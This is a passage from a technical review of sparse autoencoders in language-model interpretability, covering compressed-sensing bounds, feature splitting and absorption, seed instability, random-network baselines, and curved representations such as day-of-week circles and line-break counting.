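### How many dimensions a million features need

Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, gives a more precise account of when sparse features can share a space. It studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the original numbers are zero. If there are *N* possible features and at most *K* are active at once, recovery is possible with high probability when the number of dimensions *M* satisfies:

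M ≥ c K ln(N/K)

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the details. With a million possible features and 100 active, *N*/*K* is 10,000, whose natural logarithm is about 9.21, so the bound is about 921*c* dimensions. The original LLaMA language model with 6.7 billion parameters represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 4,096 numbers, which would be enough if *c* were below about 4.4.

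This makes superposition on a large scale plausible, but the guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Each activation vector must be a weighted sum of fixed feature directions.
- The limit of *K* active features must hold for every input, or nearly so.
- The directions must have the restricted isometry property, which means roughly that any small group of them is close to being at right angles.
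- The recovery method must know the directions. Klindt and colleagues call this unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers also have to learn the dictionary.
- The method must be free to search for the sparsest explanation of each vector, which can take many steps.

The list does not include independence, but correlations between features can still affect *K*. If each of a million features is independently active one time in 10,000, the number active averages 100 and almost never exceeds 150. If features tend to occur in groups, the average could still be 100 while some inputs activate 1,000. With *K* = 1,000, the bound rises to about 6,900 dimensions.

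How fast the bound grows also depends on what we hold fixed. With 100 features active at once, doubling the number of possible features from one million to two million adds only 100 × ln 2, or about 69, dimensions. But if each feature keeps the same chance of being active, doubling the number of features also doubles the number active at once, so the bound doubles too. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses this second assumption, so the number of features its networks can store grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

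A language model may not need to meet compressed sensing's standard of exact recovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can tolerate errors in recovering its features as long as they are too small to harm its output. It could therefore use fewer dimensions than exact recovery requires. A researcher who wants a complete list of the model's features has a harder task than the model does.

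### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features in superposition, finding them is a sparse coding problem. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that interpretability uses sparse coding in the opposite direction from neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually think of neurons as the elements of a sparse code for the outside world, while interpretability researchers treat the neurons' activity as the data and look for a sparse code that describes it.

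In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether a sparse autoencoder could recover features. On artificial data built from known sparse features, it learned directions almost identical to the true ones. Their results for a small language model were inconclusive, and they thought the autoencoders might have been too small or trained too briefly. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues and, separately, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable directions in language models.

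The table compares Olshausen and Field's equations with those of the sparse autoencoder used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024).

| | Sparse coding, 1996 | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An image patch, *I* | An activation vector, *x* |
| Reconstruction | Î = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ | x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ |
| Coefficients | The values of aᵢ that minimize the cost, found by repeated adjustment | fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ), calculated once |
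| Cost | ‖I − Î‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ) | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ |

In the autoencoder, *f*ᵢ is the activation of latent *i* and *d*ᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The encoder weights *e*ᵢ determine what activates the latent, and *b* and *c*ᵢ are learned constants. The factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty just by lengthening its directions. Olshausen and Field also had to prevent this problem.

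The autoencoder's cost function is very similar to Olshausen and Field's. Since the ReLU prevents negative activations, the autoencoder's penalty is equivalent to |*x*|, one of the three penalties they tried. The penalty has a separate term for each element, which reflects the same assumption that the elements are independent, and neither cost function has a term for meaning.

The biggest change was in how the coefficients are calculated. In the 1996 model, the units compete over each image, so an active unit can suppress others that would account for the same part of it. A latent in a sparse autoencoder depends only on its own weighted sum of the activations. The latents still compete during training, because redundant latents increase the loss, but they can't affect one another when the autoencoder encodes a new input.

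The earlier dictionary for two-pixel patches, with one function for each pixel and a third for both, shows what this loses. The third latent should be active when both pixels are equally bright and silent when only one is lit. It calculates a weighted sum of the two pixels plus a constant. To stay silent for a single lit pixel of any brightness, it can have no positive weight and no positive constant, but then it never becomes active. Weights of 1 and a constant of −1 work for pixels with a brightness of 1, but the latent then gives the same response to one pixel with a brightness of 2 as to two pixels with a brightness of 1. Repeated adjustment avoids this error because the unit for the bright pixel fully accounts for it, so the third unit stays silent.

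O'Neill and colleagues prove more generally that an encoder of this type can't find the right coefficients for every possible input if two or more features can be active at once, there are more features than dimensions, and the conditions for compressed sensing hold. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs can vary in only as many dimensions as the activations do, which is too few to match all the sparse combinations. O'Neill and colleagues call the shortfall the amortisation gap because the encoder uses one learned mapping instead of a separate search for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder as this kind of approximation to sparse coding.

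The theorem covers all possible sparse inputs, so it does not establish the size of the gap for a particular language model. O'Neill and colleagues therefore compared encoders in experiments. On artificial data, encoders with an extra layer recovered the true coefficients more accurately, with little additional computation. These encoders could also produce more interpretable latents when trained on GPT-2, an early language model.

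Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic methods that search for the best coefficients, but chose a sparse autoencoder, partly because it is easier to train on very large amounts of data and partly because it is weaker. A powerful search might find features in the activations that the model can't access. An autoencoder is similar to one of the model's own layers, so it should have a similar ability to pick out features. This is a good argument for the model they studied, which had only one layer. In a deeper model, later layers could together perform a calculation that a single step can't, so the autoencoder might miss features that the model uses.

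### Judging a dictionary by whether people can name its elements

Olshausen and Field could compare their results with measurements of real simple cells, but researchers who study language models have no list of known features to check against. Bricken and colleagues found no simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working that satisfied them, so they set three criteria instead. People should be able to describe what activates a latent, its effects on the model should match that description, and the latents together should account for much of what the layer does.

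The first criterion judges a feature by whether people can describe what it means, which was not a test in 1996. A latent that reduces reconstruction error but has no describable meaning disappoints an interpretability researcher, even if the model does use that direction. The assumption behind this standard, as Klindt and colleagues put it, is that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

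Features that are easy to name don't necessarily describe the data accurately. O'Neill and colleagues mention a study of vision networks in which K-means, a method that assigns each input to a single group, scored higher for interpretability than sparse autoencoders. K-means is equivalent to a sparse code with one active element, so it can't represent an input as a combination of features.

Bricken and colleagues applied their criteria to a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on one with 4,096 latents and judged its typical latent interpretable. Anthropic then scaled up the method in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in 2024 and again as a preprint in 2026. Templeton and colleagues, who included Cunningham, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language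 model.

| Latents | Share that never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Latents remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | About 2% | About 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | About 65% | About 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token. In the largest autoencoder, this was less than 0.001% of the total, a far smaller share than any estimate for the cortex. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

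Some latents had very specific meanings. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. To check their descriptions, they asked another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate passages that activated a latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clear match). They did this for a few latents chosen because they were easy to describe, and assessed a random sample separately. The ratings measure only whether the concept is present when the latent is active, so the bridge latent could score 3 every time and still miss most mentions of the bridge.

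## Whether features found in language models have single, stable meanings

A latent with high ratings, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, may still have more than one meaning, and it may not reappear if researchers train the autoencoder again. The best evidence for single meanings comes from people who compared dictionary elements with neurons.

### How dictionary elements compare with neurons

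One member of Bricken and colleagues' team rated how interpretable 162 neurons and latents were. The rater saw examples from across each one's range of activation, which matters because strong activations can share a meaning that weaker ones lack. The latents were rated substantially more interpretable than the neurons, but this was one person's judgement.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison using two networks that classify photographs, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated an element and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time.

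The researchers chose 80 neurons from each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned a ten-element dictionary from the activations of the neuron's layer, and tested the element that was most often strongest across those images. The published version of the study reports 16,835 responses from 481 people.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary elements |
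|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment controlled for a shortcut. If all the strongly activating images show fish and the others show dogs, people can choose the fish without noticing what the element responds to. After adjusting for differences between participants and elements, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times higher for dictionary elements, compared with 1.6 times in the first experiment, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the study, which recruited 560 people, had a different third experiment, in which dictionary elements also did better (80.0% against 74.1%).

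The advantage of dictionary elements over neurons grew in deeper layers but was moderate. In the second experiment, assuming people either recognized the pattern or guessed, they recognized it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary elements. Many neurons therefore had a recognizable pattern too, at least in the images that activated them most.

Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization instead of sparse autoencoders. This method allows no negative numbers in the dictionary or the coefficients. Their result supports looking for directions rather than interpreting single units, but it does not show that each latent in a language model has one meaning. The test also leaves out weaker activations, where a second meaning might appear.

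### Three colours and three shapes

A latent with one clear meaning may still be the wrong unit for describing a model. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example similar to Thorpe's coloured shapes in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Suppose a model represents an object by adding a direction for its colour to a direction for its shape, with three possible colours and three possible shapes. Six dictionary elements, one for each colour and each shape, are enough. But an autoencoder with too many latents might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

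Smith attributes this to the size of the dictionary. The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder more likely to learn the combinations. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that a red triangle is the sum of the red and triangle directions.

| | Six parts | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active for a red triangle | Red and triangle | Red triangle |
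| Coefficients | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty (sum of coefficients) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

An autoencoder with six latents is too small for the second dictionary. One with nine latents can use it to lower the penalty for every object without losing accuracy. With three properties of ten values each, there are 30 parts and 1,000 combinations, so a larger dictionary can include many more combinations.

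Each of the nine latents would be easy to name, and people would probably match new pictures to it accurately. But none of them stands for red. If a later layer of the model responds to the direction for red, the dictionary spreads that one cause over three latents.

The dictionary of combinations also generalizes poorly. Suppose the training data contained every object except the red triangle, so the autoencoder learned only eight latents. The six parts can still represent a red triangle exactly. Without negative coefficients, the closest approximation from the eight combinations activates the other two red objects and the other two triangles at once, which still misses a third of the vector's squared length.

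In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one latent for every input in its training data. Smith credits Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, with pointing out that this makes the limit of ever-larger dictionaries uninteresting.

### Splitting and absorption

Latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for scientists that splits into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

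Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting on a task with known answers, identifying a word's first letter. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they trained a classifier that could use one latent, then one that could use two, and so on. If adding the second latent greatly improves the classifier's F1 score, the letter is probably split between the two latents. In one autoencoder, this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders, as the coloured-shapes example would suggest.

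The same study describes a related problem called feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, suppose a model represents the word "lion" as the sum of a direction for words beginning with L and a direction for lions. Using a separate latent for each direction gives a sparsity penalty of 2. If the lion latent's direction includes the L component, that latent can represent the word by itself with a penalty of 1.41. The L latent then does not activate on "lion", although it still activates on "lamp" and "ladder".

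Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still appears to match its label. Suppose there are 100 equally common words beginning with L, and other latents have absorbed ten of them. Every word that activates the L latent begins with L, so someone who reads only its active examples will find no mistakes. But the latent misses 10% of the words it appears to stand for, and its description doesn't show which ones. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser autoencoders, so enlarging the dictionary does not solve the problem.

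Splitting could still be harmless if small dictionaries contained the basic features and large ones only added detail. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary provides a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further, and found problems with both small and large dictionaries.

Researchers tested completeness by moving latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace latents in the smaller autoencoder that behaved similarly. Others improved the smaller autoencoder when added, so they carried information it had missed.

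To test whether latents could be broken down, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many of these directions were combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder. The same procedure could recover the three colours and three shapes from the nine combinations in Smith's example.

The small dictionaries were therefore incomplete, while many latents in the large ones combined simpler parts. Such latents can still be meaningful, just as "red triangle" is a meaningful description, but the meanings researchers find depend partly on the dictionary size they choose.

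### Training again with a different seed

The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's initial weights, also affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

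Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

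By this generous standard, about 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders. About 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents were active for 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones when comparing the effects. Removing the stable latents still did more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next token. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatically written descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

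The unstable latents changed direction from seed to seed, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can reach every point on it with non-negative coefficients, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in the first set matches one in the second, since the nearest are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), but both sets describe the same plane.

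Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data in which each point was a sum of eight features, drawn from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost every time, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

If the same thing happens in language models, the region may be a real part of the model while the meanings of individual latents within it depend on the seed. This could happen with concepts that vary along several dimensions. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but some of the unstable latents in GPT-2 may have other causes.

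A latent's stability across seeds shows that the data and the training objective determine it, but the model may still compute with the latent's parts. In Smith's example, every seed could lead to the same nine combinations because the objective favours them.

### How much data a reproducible dictionary needs

The amount of training data also affects the dictionary, even when the autoencoder's overall quality hardly changes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million.

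They first paired each latent with one in the reference, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A match was strict only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives results for two types of autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B. One uses the ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and the other, BatchTopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch.

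| Training tokens | Strict matches, ReLU | Strict matches, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction quality approached the reference much sooner. In one ReLU configuration, replacing the model's activations with reconstructions preserved 99.3% of its predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million, where 0% is the performance with activations set to zero. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual latents are reproducible.

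Pairs that did not strictly match could have quite different meanings. In one such pair, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs, such as those followed by "than".

Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a seed. If they did, strict matches might be rarer between autoencoders that differ in both seed and data.

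### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

An interpretable latent might also reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

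For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 latents and had a language model describe what activated each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for latents from random networks as for latents from trained networks.

The scores fell almost to chance in a control condition where the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. This left a given word with no consistent representation.

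This may explain why a random network can produce interpretable latents. It scrambles the vector for "cat" in a similar way each time, so a latent can still respond reliably to that word. The latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model had learned more abstract features.

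Bricken and colleagues had found that interpretability scores distinguished trained models from random ones, but their models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The method may still find learned features in large models, but a high average score is not enough to show that it has.

Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score well. Stability and interpretability are therefore different evidence, and a latent with both is less likely to be an accident of training than one that is only interpretable.

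### Whether the latents are useful

Researchers can test latents without a list of true features by measuring how useful the latents are. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should detect those concepts well, especially when there are few training examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that used sparse autoencoder latents with ones that used the model's activations directly. They tested both under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced categories, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data. The classifiers using latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

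Smith's team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests not seen in training. A simple weighted sum of the model's activations did better than classifiers built from a few latents, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Absorption may be one reason for such failures, since a latent that misses arbitrary examples of a concept detects it poorly.

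Both studies tested concepts that the researchers could already name and label. They did not measure whether an autoencoder can reveal a concept nobody thought to look for, which is its main attraction. The results do weaken the claim that latents are the concepts a model relies on, because such latents should have made good classifiers.

The 2026 results are mixed. In the ReLU configuration described above, Ghosh and colleagues found that a single latent could identify a chosen concept with 80.5% accuracy after training on 500 million tokens, and 75.6% after only 5 million. Useful latents can therefore appear long before the dictionary is reproducible. But when they suppressed latents to remove a subject from the model's knowledge, the score was only 0.009 with the full data, on a measure where higher is better. These tests compare autoencoders with one another, so the good scores do not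 show that autoencoders outperform simpler methods.

### Better autoencoders and more modest claims

One response to these problems is to change the autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on GPT-2, with about the same number of active latents per token.

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
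| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK keeps the 64 largest activations for each token. HierarchicalTopK is also trained to reconstruct the input well from fewer activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the more accurate types were less stable. The researchers avoided the trade-off by taking the latents that reappeared most often across several autoencoders and using them to initialize a new one. After brief training, its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

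Other designs address splitting. Matryoshka autoencoders contain small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each small dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages it to keep general features. In Smith's example, an inner dictionary with six latents would have to use parts to represent every object exactly, but the outer dictionary could still add combinations.

A different response is to stop looking for one correct dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues liken dictionary size to a microscope's resolution, so a latent for scientists and a latent for Einstein can both be right at different scales. They add that a tool's resolution should match distinctions the model has learned, and how to tell when it does is still an open problem. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other ways to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

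The second option is reasonable for finding evidence of a particular concept, since a latent for red triangles is enough to show that a model represents some red things. Showing that a model has no dangerous concept requires much more evidence, because a general latent may have gaps, a larger dictionary may contain something a smaller one missed, and one trained with another seed may divide the same region differently.

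## Whether features in language models are active independently of one another

A latent can have one clear meaning and still depend on other latents, just as Thorpe's unit for red depends on his unit for green. Sparse autoencoders do not test for this dependence, because their training objective treats latents as independent. The evidence has to come from counting how often latents are active together and from studying the activations directly.

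### Where a sparse autoencoder assumes independence

Consider an autoencoder with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, trained on a text of *T* tokens. If *f*ₜᵢ is the activation of latent *i* on token *t*, and every dictionary direction has length 1, the loss is:

L = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fₜᵢ

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, treat the penalty as a prior, as Olshausen and Field did. The prior is proportional to:

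e^(−λ Σₜ Σᵢ fₜᵢ) = Πₜ Πᵢ e^(−λ fₜᵢ)

The product over *i* is the independence assumption of the 1996 model. The product over *t* adds a second assumption, that each token is a separate draw from the same distribution, as if the text had no order. (This derivation ignores the encoder, which limits the coefficients an autoencoder can produce.)

Other types of autoencoder make similar assumptions. TopK fixes the number of active latents and treats every set of that size as equally likely. Under this assumption, with 64 active latents out of 16,384, learning that one latent is active lowers the chance that any other is active from 0.391% to 0.385%, so the latents are almost independent. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number of active latents vary but still treat all sets of a given size as equally likely.

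These preferences are built into the method, and a low loss does not confirm them. If two latents are each active on 10% of tokens, always with a strength of 1, their combined contribution to the penalty averages 0.2λ whether they always occur together, never do, or coincide on 1% of tokens as independence predicts. Shuffling the order of the activation vectors doesn't change the loss either.

The assumption of independence still influences what the autoencoder learns. A penalty based on a better prior would be smaller for a likely pair of latents than for an unlikely one. The standard penalty does not depend on how likely the pair is, so when two features often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by learning one latent for the combination, as it did with red triangles.

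### Latents that are active together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped an autoencoder's latents by how often they were active in the same block of text, without using the latents' directions. The autoencoder had about 16,000 latents and was trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The text came from 50,000 documents, divided into blocks of 256 tokens.

When the latents were split into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split roughly into chats and dialogue and scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. A classifier predicted a latent's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did from random directions. A second test, which compared these groups with groups based on direction alone, gave a result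 954 standard deviations above chance. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, but these figures do not measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations above chance.

A shared topic is enough to produce this kind of dependence. Suppose half of all blocks contain code, and two latents are active only in code blocks, each in 20% of them, independently of the other. Each is then active in 10% of all blocks. If they were independent across all blocks, both would be active in 1% of them, but both are active in 2%. Similarly, local contrast in natural images makes filter outputs vary together.

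Li and colleagues counted two latents as occurring together even if they were active 200 tokens apart, so their result is more about which latents appear in the same document than which are active in the same activation vector. Feature splitting may also explain some of the clustering in direction. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that features are unrelated directions that are active independently of one another.

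### Circles for days and months

Some dependence between features comes from the shape of a representation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature by whether it can be divided. A feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds of the second.

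Points on a circle can't be described by two independent coordinates. If each day of the week is represented as a point (*x*, *y*) on a circle of radius 1, then *x*² + *y*² = 1, so the value of *x* restricts the value of *y*. For example, when *x* is 1, *y* must be 0. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the coordinates are uncorrelated but still strongly dependent. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because the new coordinates satisfy the same equation.

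Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping dictionary elements with similar directions, then reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions showed the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th on a combined measure of irreducibility, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

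The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. The researchers moved the prompt's day to a different day's point on the circle and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for the token. GPT-2 also has circles but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

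Researchers have since questioned how much the circle itself explains. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite a study in which Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. They also tested whether the circle represents continuous time, in which case late on Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had seen a shift of this kind, but in Llama-3.1-8B clock times caused a shift of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

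Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large movement in a direction that did separate early from late changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's later activity changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

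This makes the days look more like seven ordinary features packed into a plane, similar to the five features that formed a pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition*. But they still aren't independent, because when the Monday state is active, the other six are normally off, and their order around the circle reflects how the days are related.

### What a model computes with a curve

The clearest account of a model calculating with a curved representation concerns line breaks. Many documents limit the number of characters on a line, so a model continuing one has to predict when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this from tokens that come without character counts.

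They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The model uses the curve in three stages:

1. Several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let one token draw on earlier ones, together estimate the current character count. Similar heads estimate the line's width from previous lines.
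2. Other heads compare the two estimates to find how many characters remain.
3. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it expects next. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum with a threshold can decide whether to break the line.

A simplified example with a circle shows why the second stage needs a curve. Suppose each character moves a point by 2 degrees, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product, which is highest on this circle when the angles match. If the head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the best match is at a count of 45, five characters before the limit. The same rotation works for every width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep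 growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

In the real model, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before this transformation and close to 1 after it. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account on a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line. The last line had reached 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. In the six dimensions of the curve, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions altogether substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

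The account also led the researchers to a way of misleading the model. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the passage drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

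### How local latents cover a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve because a family of ten crosscoder latents followed it. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers. One latent was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. For most character counts, about two latents were active at once. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

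The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, the latents point outwards at equal intervals, and the penalty is the smallest sum of coefficients that reproduces a point. Four latents (right, up, left and down) can reconstruct every point exactly. Adding more does not improve the reconstruction, but it reduces the penalty.

| Latents | Highest penalty at any point | Part of the circle where each latent is active |
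|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | One half |
| 8 | 1.08 | One quarter |
| 16 | 1.02 | One eighth |

With more latents, each covers a narrower range of character counts and is easier to name. If a latent's examples all had 35 to 55 characters, a reader would reasonably call it monosemantic. Its label would be accurate, but the model uses the count itself, which no single latent represents.

The latents are far from independent. When ten of them are evenly spaced around a circle, each is active over a fifth of the circle. If all positions are equally common, any two latents would be active together 4% of the time if they were independent. Instead, neighbours are active together 10% of the time, and other pairs never are.

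Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this tiling from capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents represents every point on a manifold (here, a curved structure with few dimensions). On artificial data made from manifolds, capture worked best when the autoencoder used about four latents per input. Using fewer made unrelated manifolds share latents, and using more made many redundant latents respond to each point. In real models, they found a mixture of capture and tiling that they call dilution. Some latents covered narrow ranges while others overlapped heavily, so the manifold's shape was hard to see from any one latent.

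They suggest this explains some earlier failures, including latents differing between random seeds. Increasing one latent can also push an activation off the curve. For example, moving the rightmost point of the unit circle up by 1 puts it 1.41 from the centre, where no normal activation lies.

The joint activity of latents may reveal a manifold's shape even when single latents do not. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a coupling to each pair of latents, much as Garrigues and Olshausen had done for images. The coupling is positive if the two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend not to be. In the artificial data, groups based on these couplings matched the true manifolds. Grouping latents only by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not always work. Using couplings is less reliable in real models because some latents respond to several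 things, but Bhalla and colleagues consider such searches for groups the best option available.

### Dependence from one token to the next

The assumption that tokens are independent draws conflicts with the way text stays on a subject for many tokens. For example, a latent for courtroom scenes might be active on 1% of all tokens, in unbroken runs averaging 100 tokens. When it is active on one token, it has a 99% chance of being active on the next, but the autoencoder's prior still puts that chance at 1%.

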